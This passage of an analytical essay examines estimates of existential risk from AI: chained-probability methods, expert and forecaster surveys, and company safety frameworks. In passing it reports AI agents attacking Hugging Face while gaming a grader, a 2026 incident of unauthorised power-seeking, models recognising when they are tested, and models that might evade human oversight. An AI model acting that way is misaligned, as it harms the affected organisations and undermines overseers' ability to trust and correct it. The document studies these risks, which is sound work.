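*AI Survival Stories* reverses Carlsmith's question but, like him, multiplies the chances that successive things go wrong. The failure of a technical plateau is also much the same event as Carlsmith's feasibility step. An objection that Soares raised against Carlsmith therefore applies to both methods. People like to look reasonably uncertain, so they give each step a probability near 50%, and with n steps the answer comes out near 1 in 2ⁿ. Three steps give 12.5%, four give 6.25%, which is the moderate optimist's result, and six give 1.6%. Someone who knew nothing about the subject could get any of these figures by choosing how many steps to divide the question into.

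Soares thinks the later probabilities should often be extreme. If the world has already passed through several stages of a predicted disaster, there is probably an underlying reason that also makes the remaining stages likely. For example, a society too disorganised to solve alignment may also be too disorganised to respond to a trillion-dollar accident.

Carlsmith agrees that this bias is possible but replies that some claims really do require many things to happen. His example is a prediction that somebody will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, which ought to be judged by considering each part. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he adds that not breaking a claim into parts can hide how much has to happen for it to be true. He also redid the estimate with three premises, at 65%,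 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This was a weak test, as he more or less admits, because he already knew the six-step answer and tried to be consistent with it.

A small survey by Bates gives some evidence on the size of the bias. He asked 42 people from online communities concerned with AI risk to estimate the chance that AGI, once invented, would escape control and cause a catastrophe, both directly and through a version of Carlsmith's steps. The direct estimates averaged 23.2%, and the product of the average answers for each step was 18.7%. Among the 14 who described themselves as at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Multiplying lowered the answer, as Soares would expect, but by about a fifth to a quarter rather than by a factor of ten. However, the same people answered both ways and may have adjusted one answer to fit the other. The gap was larger for Daniel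 Kokotajlo, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, whose six figures multiply to 44% but whose overall estimate was 65%.

The opposite bias comes from listing too few ways to survive, which makes the estimate of doom too high. To illustrate what he considers a fairer framing, Soares supposes that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that works on alignment seriously and competently. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which he does not endorse, the chance of having all three is only 22.5%. Carlsmith objects that humanity might survive without all three, since a mediocre research community could still solve an easy problem.

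Four survival stories may likewise be too few, or too broad. Cappelen and his co-authors describe three routes to a ban: careful reflection, persuasion by AI systems themselves, and accidents. Someone might give a ban a 20% chance as a single story. If the same person considered the routes in turn and gave each a 20% chance if the earlier ones failed, the chance of a ban would be 1 − 0.8³, or 49%.

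The philosophers also consider stranger ways to escape catastrophe, including a run of good luck, a merger of humans with AI, and a permanent stalemate between hostile AIs. They treat most of these as special cases of alignment or oversight, and note that luck would have to hold repeatedly for thousands of years. They accept that an analyst could add a category for other stories, but see no reason to think it would prove the strong optimist right. Even a 30% chance of some unlisted escape would lower the pessimist's figure only from 66% to 46%.

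A formula can also represent more than one route to disaster. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), p₁ is the chance of transformative AI and p₂ the chance that it then takes over. A takeover turns out well only if the AI is both well aligned and corrigible, meaning open to correction, so two paths lead to doom:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, the result is 18.75%, three times what a single chain of four steps would give. Participants in the workshop on *A Model-Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* thought that Carlsmith's chain leaned towards optimism, but that replacing it with a chain of requirements for survival would lean towards pessimism. They wanted analysts to balance the two. An analyst could also give the long and short versions to different groups of people to see how much the format affects the answer.

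### Ranges instead of single values

A single figure such as 40% doesn't show how unsure its author is. Replacing single figures with ranges can change the result in a surprising way. Suppose there are three independent steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. Each step averages 50%, so multiplying single values gives 0.5³, or 12.5%. With ranges, there are eight equally likely combinations.

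| Steps at 90% | Combinations | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 | 0.1% |

The mean of the eight results is still 12.5%, but the median, halfway between the fourth and fifth, is only 4.5%. The danger is small in most combinations, and one very dangerous combination accounts for nearly three-quarters of the mean. A low value shrinks the product drastically, while a high value at best leaves it almost unchanged, so high and low values do not cancel out.

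If one hidden fact, such as the true difficulty of alignment, made the probabilities of all three steps high together or low together, the mean would rise to 36.5%. This illustrates Soares's point about underlying causes.

Bates applied this reasoning to the survey, using a method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why people have found no alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Slightly more than half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or higher. Bates's headline figure of 1.6% was a geometric mean, an average that very small values pull down strongly.

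Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, but that does not make the chance of catastrophe 1.6%. An analyst whose own uncertainty matched the three-step example should still put the chance of catastrophe at 12.5%, because the worst combination is as likely as any other. A reader commenting on the online version of *Dissolving AI Risk* made a similar point, and recalculating the survey with ordinary averages gave 9.7%. Bates replied that any single figure is misleading here and that the spread matters more.

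It is also unclear what the spread means. Another comment on the essay describes two people who both put the chance of survival at 50%. One thinks the outcome depends on something like a coin toss, while the other thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy or nearly impossible. Their survey answers would be identical, although only the second believes that there are separate safe and dangerous worlds. Drawing each answer from a different respondent also ignores any tendency for one person to be optimistic or pessimistic throughout. Ten of the 42 respondents gave at least one probability below 10%, and five of those gave two or more, which suggests that some people were consistently optimistic. Bates thought this pattern was too weak to overturn the result.

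The simulation supports the narrower conclusion that much of the average risk comes from a minority of very bad cases, so finding out whether the world is in one of them could be worth more than refining the average. Bates also warned against complacency about low figures. A donor would think very hard before giving bone marrow to a stranger if the operation carried a 1.6% chance of death.

### What has changed since 2022

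Feasibility is close to settled. Models already find flaws in important software faster than any person could, and they carry out plans for hours or days. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which reworks Carlsmith's premises, lists as a precondition that some systems will know that they are AI and whether they are in training or deployment. Højmark and colleagues have since found models that sometimes recognise when they are being tested. With 44 years left, 65% is far too low, even though a strict reader could say that no current system understands power well enough to qualify, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face misjudged what their grader would check.

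Incentives are settled too. Carlsmith's main doubt was that specialised programs might be enough, and the leading companies now sell general agents. Setting both steps to 100% and leaving his other four figures alone gives

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099, or 9.9%.

This is close to his revised total, and it assumes no change in his view of how dangerous the systems are. With the same update, Garfinkel's old figures give 1.7% and Soares's give 81%. These estimates still differ by a factor of 48, so the arrival of capable agents has removed only a small part of the disagreement. Their arrival may also have changed the probabilities of the remaining steps, because earlier systems leave less time for safety research.

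The o3 experiment gives grounds for pessimism about the difficulty of alignment, while the work of Kutasov and colleagues gives grounds for optimism. Someone who started at 40% could reasonably raise or lower that estimate.

On high-impact failure, the July 2026 incident was a real case of unauthorised power-seeking, though its cost was nowhere near a trillion dollars. It was the sort of warning Carlsmith hoped would come first. Soares had predicted that society would squander such warnings, as it had the lessons of the coronavirus pandemic. OpenAI's failure to act on the early signs supports Soares's prediction, but one company's slowness over a few weeks is weak evidence of how governments would react to something far worse.

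Nothing since 2022 has tested the last two steps directly. The catastrophe step is mainly a question of values, which experiments cannot settle. The disempowerment step is at least partly a factual question, and it divided Bates's respondents more than any other step, with self-described experts averaging 76% and the whole group 57%.

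## Asking experts and forecasters for probabilities

Bates surveyed only people from online communities concerned with AI risk, so the average answers may be far from what most AI researchers believe. Other researchers have used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts, to question thousands of AI specialists, as well as people with strong forecasting records. The median probabilities they obtained for an AI catastrophe range from 0.38% to about 10%, partly because respondents disagree and partly because they were asked different questions.

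### How a sound elicitation works

A forecasting question should be precise enough that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will AI go badly?" is too vague to pass this test. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters, tries to ask questions that pass. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. People could still disagree about whether a system met this definition, so the panel forecasts when most of its own members will agree that one has. Anybody can check that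 forecast, but it is partly a forecast of the members' opinions.

Expertise in AI does not make researchers good at predicting its future. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues describe the 2,778 researchers they surveyed as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) therefore also includes superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research in which superforecasters stayed accurate for several years, but that research covered geopolitics, where forecasters can often look up how frequently similar events have happened.

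Asking for a range of dates is better than asking for one. The median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming they do, the expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The headline date of 2050 therefore assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is roughly 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%, and it does not reach 50% until about 2057. Reporting only 2050 also leaves out the 20% chance that AGI arrives by 2039.

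Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster in a place where it rains one day in five could achieve it by saying "20%" every morning. Tournaments therefore often use the Brier score,

(p − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better. Somebody who gives 90% to an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The rule rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 70%, but 0.30 by exaggerating to 100%.

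Experts can learn from one another, but in an open meeting they may defer to the most eminent person in the room, so the Delphi method keeps them anonymous. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 272 experts over three rounds. The experts gave ratings and reasons, read what others had written, and could then change their ratings. This removes disagreements that come only from misreading a definition.

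Analysts then have to combine the answers. Suppose five experts give 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 90%. Their mean is 23.6% and their median is 5%. A third method converts each probability to odds, p ÷ (1 − p), and takes the geometric mean, which gives 10.7% when converted back to a probability. The mean makes sense for an analyst who thinks any of the five might be right. The median protects against one careless answer, but it would still be 5% if the last expert had said 21% instead of 90%. The mean and median also differ in real surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the most quoted question in Grace's survey.

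### The main surveys and panels

Most of the figures in the debate come from six exercises, including Grace's survey and the Delphi study. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, Karger and colleagues asked superforecasters and several kinds of specialist about human extinction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey from University College London (UCL) that deliberately avoided probabilities. Field looked for the beliefs behind people's estimates in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). The most recent results come from LEAP, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

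| Exercise | Who answered, and when | Question | Response rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 authors from leading AI venues, 1,321 of them on this question; October 2023 | Probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 15% | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 88 superforecasters, 59 experts on AI, nuclear or biological risk, 15 on existential risk in general; 2022 | Probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Recruited panel | Medians: superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3%, existential-risk experts 4.75% |
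| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI papers; June–July 2024 | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 7.6% | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Field | 111 AI professionals and graduate students; published January 2025 | Whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 10% | 77% agreed |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI experts; late 2025 | Probability that each of 24 risks causes a catastrophe by late 2030 | Recruited panel | Above 10% for 18 risks if nobody adds safeguards |
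| Forecasting Research Institute | LEAP experts; May–June 2026 | Probability by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years | Recruited panel | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

Only the first two rows concern extinction. The first, from Grace, also includes permanent disempowerment and has no end date, while the tournament's question stops at 2100. Grace's figure is higher, as both differences would lead us to expect. Saeri and colleagues carelessly attribute an estimate of roughly 3% for extinction to the tournament's forecasters in general. That figure was the AI experts' median, about eight times the superforecasters' median.

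The Delphi study defines a catastrophe much more broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025. Five years of losses at that rate would exceed the financial threshold without any deaths, though AI would be responsible for only part of the total.

LEAP asked about an event with a lower threshold for deaths: one driven by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031. Yet the Delphi panel gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by late 2030 from a single risk, AI with dangerous capabilities. If its 18 risks above 10% were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by then would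 be more than

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

The risks overlap too heavily to be combined like this. The Delphi panel also counted gradual and intangible harms, and its figures are means, which a few high answers can raise. Even so, readers should hesitate to take both sets of numbers at face value. The Delphi study is more useful as a ranking of 24 dangers, which was its purpose. Saeri and colleagues warn that its percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

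The UCL figure of 3.4% is the share of answers that named existential risk as the main worry, not a probability. A researcher who puts extinction at 10% might still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening, while one who puts it at one in a thousand might name it because nothing could be worse. The figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers, since "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate categories. Together with existential risk, these cover at most about 10% of answers. That is still a small minority, so the survey shows that loss of control was not the main worry of most AI researchers in mid-2024, but not that they thought it unlikely.

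Policy preferences differ from probability estimates, since someone might want a slowdown because of unemployment without fearing extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. Opinion may well have shifted between the two surveys, but a change in the question or the sample could also explain the difference.

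AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the organisation ran Grace's survey again in 2024 and describes the results as "coming soon". People still quote the 2023 answers.

### What individual researchers said in autumn 2026

In September 2026, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), his post prompted warnings from staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

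Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) reports that Hubinger's estimate covered the next decade. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind calls his own figure "ridiculously high". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports a warning from Paul Christiano, a longstanding AI safety researcher.

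| Researcher | Outcome | Period | Stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | The next decade | More than 10% |
| Nanda | AI leads to human extinction | None reported | At least 10% |
| Christiano | "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" | "the very near term" | "meaningful risk" |

The three experts are making different claims, though it is easy to mistake their statements for agreement on 10%. "More than 10%" is a lower limit, so someone who believes 11% and someone who believes 80% could both agree with it. Christiano gave no number, and people might lose control without dying. Irving's doubt that anyone will settle the basic disputes in time is not an estimate of the danger, and someone could share it while putting the risk at 2% or at 60%.

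Older figures vary in the same way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes two estimates that don't specify a number of deaths: Bengio's 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", and a 10–25% chance, from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, that something goes badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization".

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same definitions. If AI killed everyone within a decade, that would almost certainly count as a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of people die. The median LEAP expert gave such a catastrophe only a 5% chance by 2050, even with rapid AI progress. Hubinger's outcome is narrower and his period is shorter, so his figure ought to be lower than the panel's, but it is at least twice as high.

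### How wording changes the answers

Grace and colleagues tested the effect of wording by randomly assigning respondents different versions of a question. They asked some when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others the same about every occupation, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

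The form of the question also affected the answers. Some respondents were asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing all tasks, and their answers implied a wait of 17 years. Others were asked for the probability by fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years for the same 50% chance.

The answers to the extinction questions differed by less, but they were logically inconsistent. One group gave a median 5% chance that AI advances in general would cause extinction or disempowerment. Another gave a median 10% chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The second estimate should have been no higher than the first, because loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome. Perhaps mentioning a specific mechanism made the disaster easier to imagine.

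Every respondent also divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of machines that can do every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean probability for the worst outcome was 9%, compared with 16.2% on the question about extinction alone. The five-outcome question assumed that such machines exist, which should have raised the figure, but having to assign probability to good outcomes as well probably lowered it.

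The largest known effect of question wording comes from the tournament organisers' research on the public. They asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways, one of which included examples of the odds of rare events, and the answers differed by a factor of nearly a million. Grace and colleagues think that AI researchers may be less suggestible because they are used to numbers. They may be right, since wording changed the median estimates of extinction risk in their survey by a factor of two at most. But an analyst should still not read much into the difference between 5% and 10%, because a change in wording can produce a difference that large.

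### Who answers and who speaks up

When response rates are low, survey results can differ greatly from the views of everyone invited. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 15% of the people invited took part, and 47% of those who answered the main extinction question put the risk at 10% or more. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 7%, if all the nonrespondents would have given a lower figure, to about 92%, if they would all have given at least 10%.

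Neither extreme is plausible, and the team worked to narrow the range. They paid participants, revealed little about the subject in advance, and found that most groups they could compare responded at similar rates. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so the sample was not mostly campaigners. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of an extremely bad outcome, which may be either because studying the risk makes people worry or because worried people are more likely to study it.

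The UCL survey offered no payment and had a lower response rate. That rate, 7.6%, includes people who started the questionnaire but did not finish it. Of the 99,516 researchers invited, 5.3% finished.

An event's audience can be much less typical than either sample. Attendees at a public Harvard event on existential risk from AI answered a version of Grace's question before the speakers began. Their median answer was 50%, ten times the AI researchers' median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who attends such events, and also to changes in wording and two more years of AI progress.

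Petitions also don't record how many people declined to sign. The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, warns of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control them. It asks the US government to support tools for slowing development if necessary. The number of signatures is good evidence that this concern is common in the industry, but we can't tell from it what proportion of employees share the concern, and the statement gives no probability.

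Social pressure can push estimates either way. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose milder words in the press to "sound sensible". But someone who works among worried colleagues may find it awkward to say that the danger is small, and critics suspect companies of exaggerating the power of their products. Anonymous questionnaires reduce these pressures, but public statements do not. People have also usually heard others' estimates before they give their own. The warnings of September 2026 came within days of one another and in response to one post, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

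### The record on AI progress

Researchers can score forecasts of what AI can do, though not yet forecasts of extinction. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The best model at the time could complete tasks of an hour and a half, and experts and superforecasters predicted about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, so a single model had accounted for most of the year's expected progress by 8 May.

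AI researchers have made larger errors. In 2023, the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics or produce publishable theorems. AI systems have already done both kinds of mathematics, including the proof about fluid flow that Genewein and colleagues mention. In the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the combined forecast for when machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Well-informed people should be about as likely to revise a forecast later as earlier, because they should already have included any shift they could foresee. A 13-year move suggests the researchers had underestimated the technology.

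They have not always erred in that direction. Researchers gave later dates in 2023 than in 2016 for 15 of the 18 milestones included in both surveys. One group of forecasters did quite well for 2025. Their median forecasts were about right on AI benchmarks, too low on companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

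That group was unusually pessimistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that three-quarters of its members gave human-level AI more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, and half expected such AI by 2030. Their success is some reason to trust their views on the pace of progress, but a much weaker reason to trust their views on the danger. A forecaster can often predict next year's benchmark score by extending the trend in past scores, but there is no such trend for AI takeovers.

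Errors about pace can still distort an estimate of risk. Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert's probability of a deadly AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow. Consider a simplified case in which these are the only two possibilities. An expert who thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance should put the overall risk at

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%.

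Raising the chance of rapid progress to 75% doubles the risk to 8%, even if the expert's view of how dangerous AI would be with or without rapid progress stays the same. Surveys from before 2025 may therefore understate the risk the same people would estimate today, but Grace's figures are a reason not to assume so. Respondents in 2023 expected advanced AI years earlier than respondents in 2022 did, yet the mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

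### Why experts disagree and what an average hides

Individual estimates cover almost the entire scale. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. To find out why estimates differ so much, Field asked AI professionals how much they agreed with nine statements about AI and safety.

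Their answers formed two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The other group sees advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent and expects it to develop drives for self-preservation. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, safety researchers averaged 1.3 for the claim that people can always turn AI off, while other academics averaged 2.9.

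The least worried participants also knew the least about safety research. Of all participants, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence (the idea behind Omohundro's chess machine) or knew only the name. Field concludes that better communication should begin with basic concepts. That may help, but the survey cannot show that people worry less because they know less. People who find an argument unconvincing seldom read more about it, and LeCun is unworried even though he knows the arguments well. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of whom Field reached through one fellowship programme.

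These clusters fit fairly well with the fault tree of Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy. Bostrom and Goertzel differed there mainly over an AI's goals, and someone who thinks of AI as a tool will see little danger in its goals. Field's participants also agreed more than the extremes suggest. Although 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them.

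An average can hide clusters like these. If half of a panel puts the risk at 1% and the other half at 49%, the mean is 25%, the same as for a panel whose members all say 25%. But nobody on the divided panel believes the average, and one good experiment on whether advanced AI resists shutdown might change half the members' minds, while the same experiment might change little on the united panel. An analyst who reports only "25%" leaves out the most useful information from the divided panel, which is how its members disagree. At a minimum, a report should show the spread of answers and the reasons given for the high and low ones.

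The right way to combine experts' estimates also depends on how much evidence they share. Suppose a patient has an even chance of being ill, and two doctors run independent tests, each of which alone would raise the chance to 80%. Together the tests justify odds of 16 to 1 (4 × 4), or about 94%. If both doctors read the same test, the chance is still 80%. AI researchers have often read the same arguments and seen the same incidents, so a hundred similar answers from them may contain little more information than ten.

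In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 models from 33 developers Grace's question. The paper warns that the answers are not independent judgements, because they probably reflect both the models' training data, which includes published polls of experts, and developers' alignment choices. Treating the 10% as new evidence would count some of the same experts twice.

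### Whether the numbers are too unreliable for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from the record of past fires, and an astronomer can calculate the path of an asteroid from an accepted theory. Estimates of extinction from AI rest on personal judgement because there is no record of similar events and no accepted theory. They also doubt that success at ordinary forecasting carries over to such a question. In their view, a government has to justify restrictions to people who disagree with them, and it can't do that with an intuition expressed as a percentage.

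Even a long track record is weak evidence of whether a forecaster's small probabilities are accurate. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated events, and none happens. There was a 37% chance of that result if the true probability of each event was 1%, and a 90% chance if it was one in a thousand. The record favours the lower figure only weakly, so a tenfold error remains quite possible even after 100 resolved questions. Forecasts of extinction are even harder to check, because there are no comparable events to practise on and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened.

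O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for the probability of a catastrophe. They think this treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. They prefer open questions, which let people say what worries them in their own words. Open questions reveal concerns that a survey about extinction would miss. But if researchers do not mention extinction, a government cannot tell from their answers whether they think it impossible or merely less urgent.

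Grace and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They say that researchers' predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth, and that the effects of wording cast doubt on the accuracy of their own results. But they argue that AI researchers are still among the people best placed to guess, that averages of many rough guesses can be fairly accurate, and that policymakers should combine these forecasts with other evidence. Averaging improves accuracy only when people's errors differ. If the whole field underestimates progress, a larger sample will narrow the margin of error without correcting the mistake.

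Another reply is that if nobody can justify an estimate of 5%, nobody can justify one in a million either, and a government that ignores the danger is acting as if the risk were small. This is correct, but it doesn't make the 5% estimate more reliable. The remaining question is how a government should decide without a trustworthy number.

Comparisons between a panellist's estimates may be more dependable than the estimates themselves. A panellist who doubles every risk will give 4% for slow progress where 2% is right and 20% for rapid progress where 10% is right, but the ratio of five between them will still be correct. The ratio would be wrong if a mistake affected only one scenario, such as a failure to imagine how well people might adapt to rapid change. Still, policymakers often need a ratio to choose between two courses of action.

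LEAP also asks questions that will have answers soon. Its median expert expects the FBI to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses for 2026 if AI progress is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. Researchers will be able to compare such forecasts with the outcomes each year and see which panellists tend to overestimate harm and which underestimate it. A panellist with a good record on fraud and infrastructure failures would deserve more trust about larger accidents, but whether to extend that trust to forecasts about the death of a tenth of humanity would still be a matter of judgement.

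## Assessing the systems that exist: company and regulatory practice

A company that has just trained a new model may have only weeks to decide whether to train it further, let its own staff use it or release it to the public. The assessments behind these decisions mostly concern harms well short of extinction, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but they already determine how real systems are developed and used.

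### From a scenario to a decision

An assessment starts with a scenario. Suppose a company worries that its new model could help a small gang black out a city. It works out which abilities the gang would need from the model and sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the model would be dangerous enough to need special safeguards. Testers then ask the model to break into copies of the control systems that power companies use. If it reaches the threshold, they test the safeguards, for example by trying to trick the model into helping with an attack it should refuse. The last steps are to record how much risk remains and decide what to do.

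OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. The second rule matters because a very capable model can do harm before release, as the attack on Hugging Face later showed.

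According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, judges the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy the model. Top management can reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a safety case into four parts: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. In the blackout example, the scope might be the model as the company sells it, with its filters switched on. The objective is that the model gives attackers no significant help. The company could argue that the model is too weak to break into control systems, or that the filters would stop it from trying, and would offer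 test results as evidence. If the company later sold an unfiltered version to security firms, the second argument would no longer hold, and readers of the safety case could see why.

### Company frameworks and legal duties

AI companies began publishing protocols of this kind in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that sixteen companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By METR's count in 2025, twelve had published one. Anthropic calls its protocol the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind calls its own the Frontier Safety Framework. Both, like OpenAI's, began with the idea that certain capabilities should trigger certain protections. Anthropic modelled its first version on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Google DeepMind uses the term "critical capability levels".

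Jackson and colleagues object that most of these thresholds are too vague to enforce consistently. A typical one is whether a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon. If 20% of novices in a trial completed a difficult laboratory step without the model and 30% completed it with the model's help, companies could reasonably disagree about whether that uplift was meaningful.

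California and the European Union now legally require parts of this practice. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk and publish their risk assessments and protective measures. According to Jackson and colleagues, the law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could plausibly contribute to an event that causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents.

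The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the accompanying Code of Practice asks signatories to model and estimate systemic risks using "state of the art" methods. The Code does not define these methods, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what they are. A company could therefore meet the requirement with a method that a nuclear regulator would reject.

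OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses both sets of rules in a single document. It applies to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models in internal use that might get around human oversight, which is close to the loss-of-control hazard. But the harms that trigger California's law are far smaller than a global catastrophe. Bostrom and Ćirković's upper benchmark of ten million deaths is 200,000 times California's figure, so a developer could comply fully without estimating the chance of extinction.

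### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI had to apply its framework to models more dangerous than those it was written for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, describes failures that appeared when staff tried a model trained to work on long tasks. The company's tests before deployment had not captured these failures. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited use. The original tests missed the problem because they were too short to give the model the many chances to do something unwanted that it had when it persisted at a long task.

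By then OpenAI was also dealing with the attack on Hugging Face. On 7 August it concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack capability. The evidence was preliminary, but OpenAI applied its strictest security rules. This was sensible, because a company that waits for proof may not get it until after an attack.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller ones to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. It estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Because monitoring takes this much computing power, competitors have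 an incentive to do less of it.

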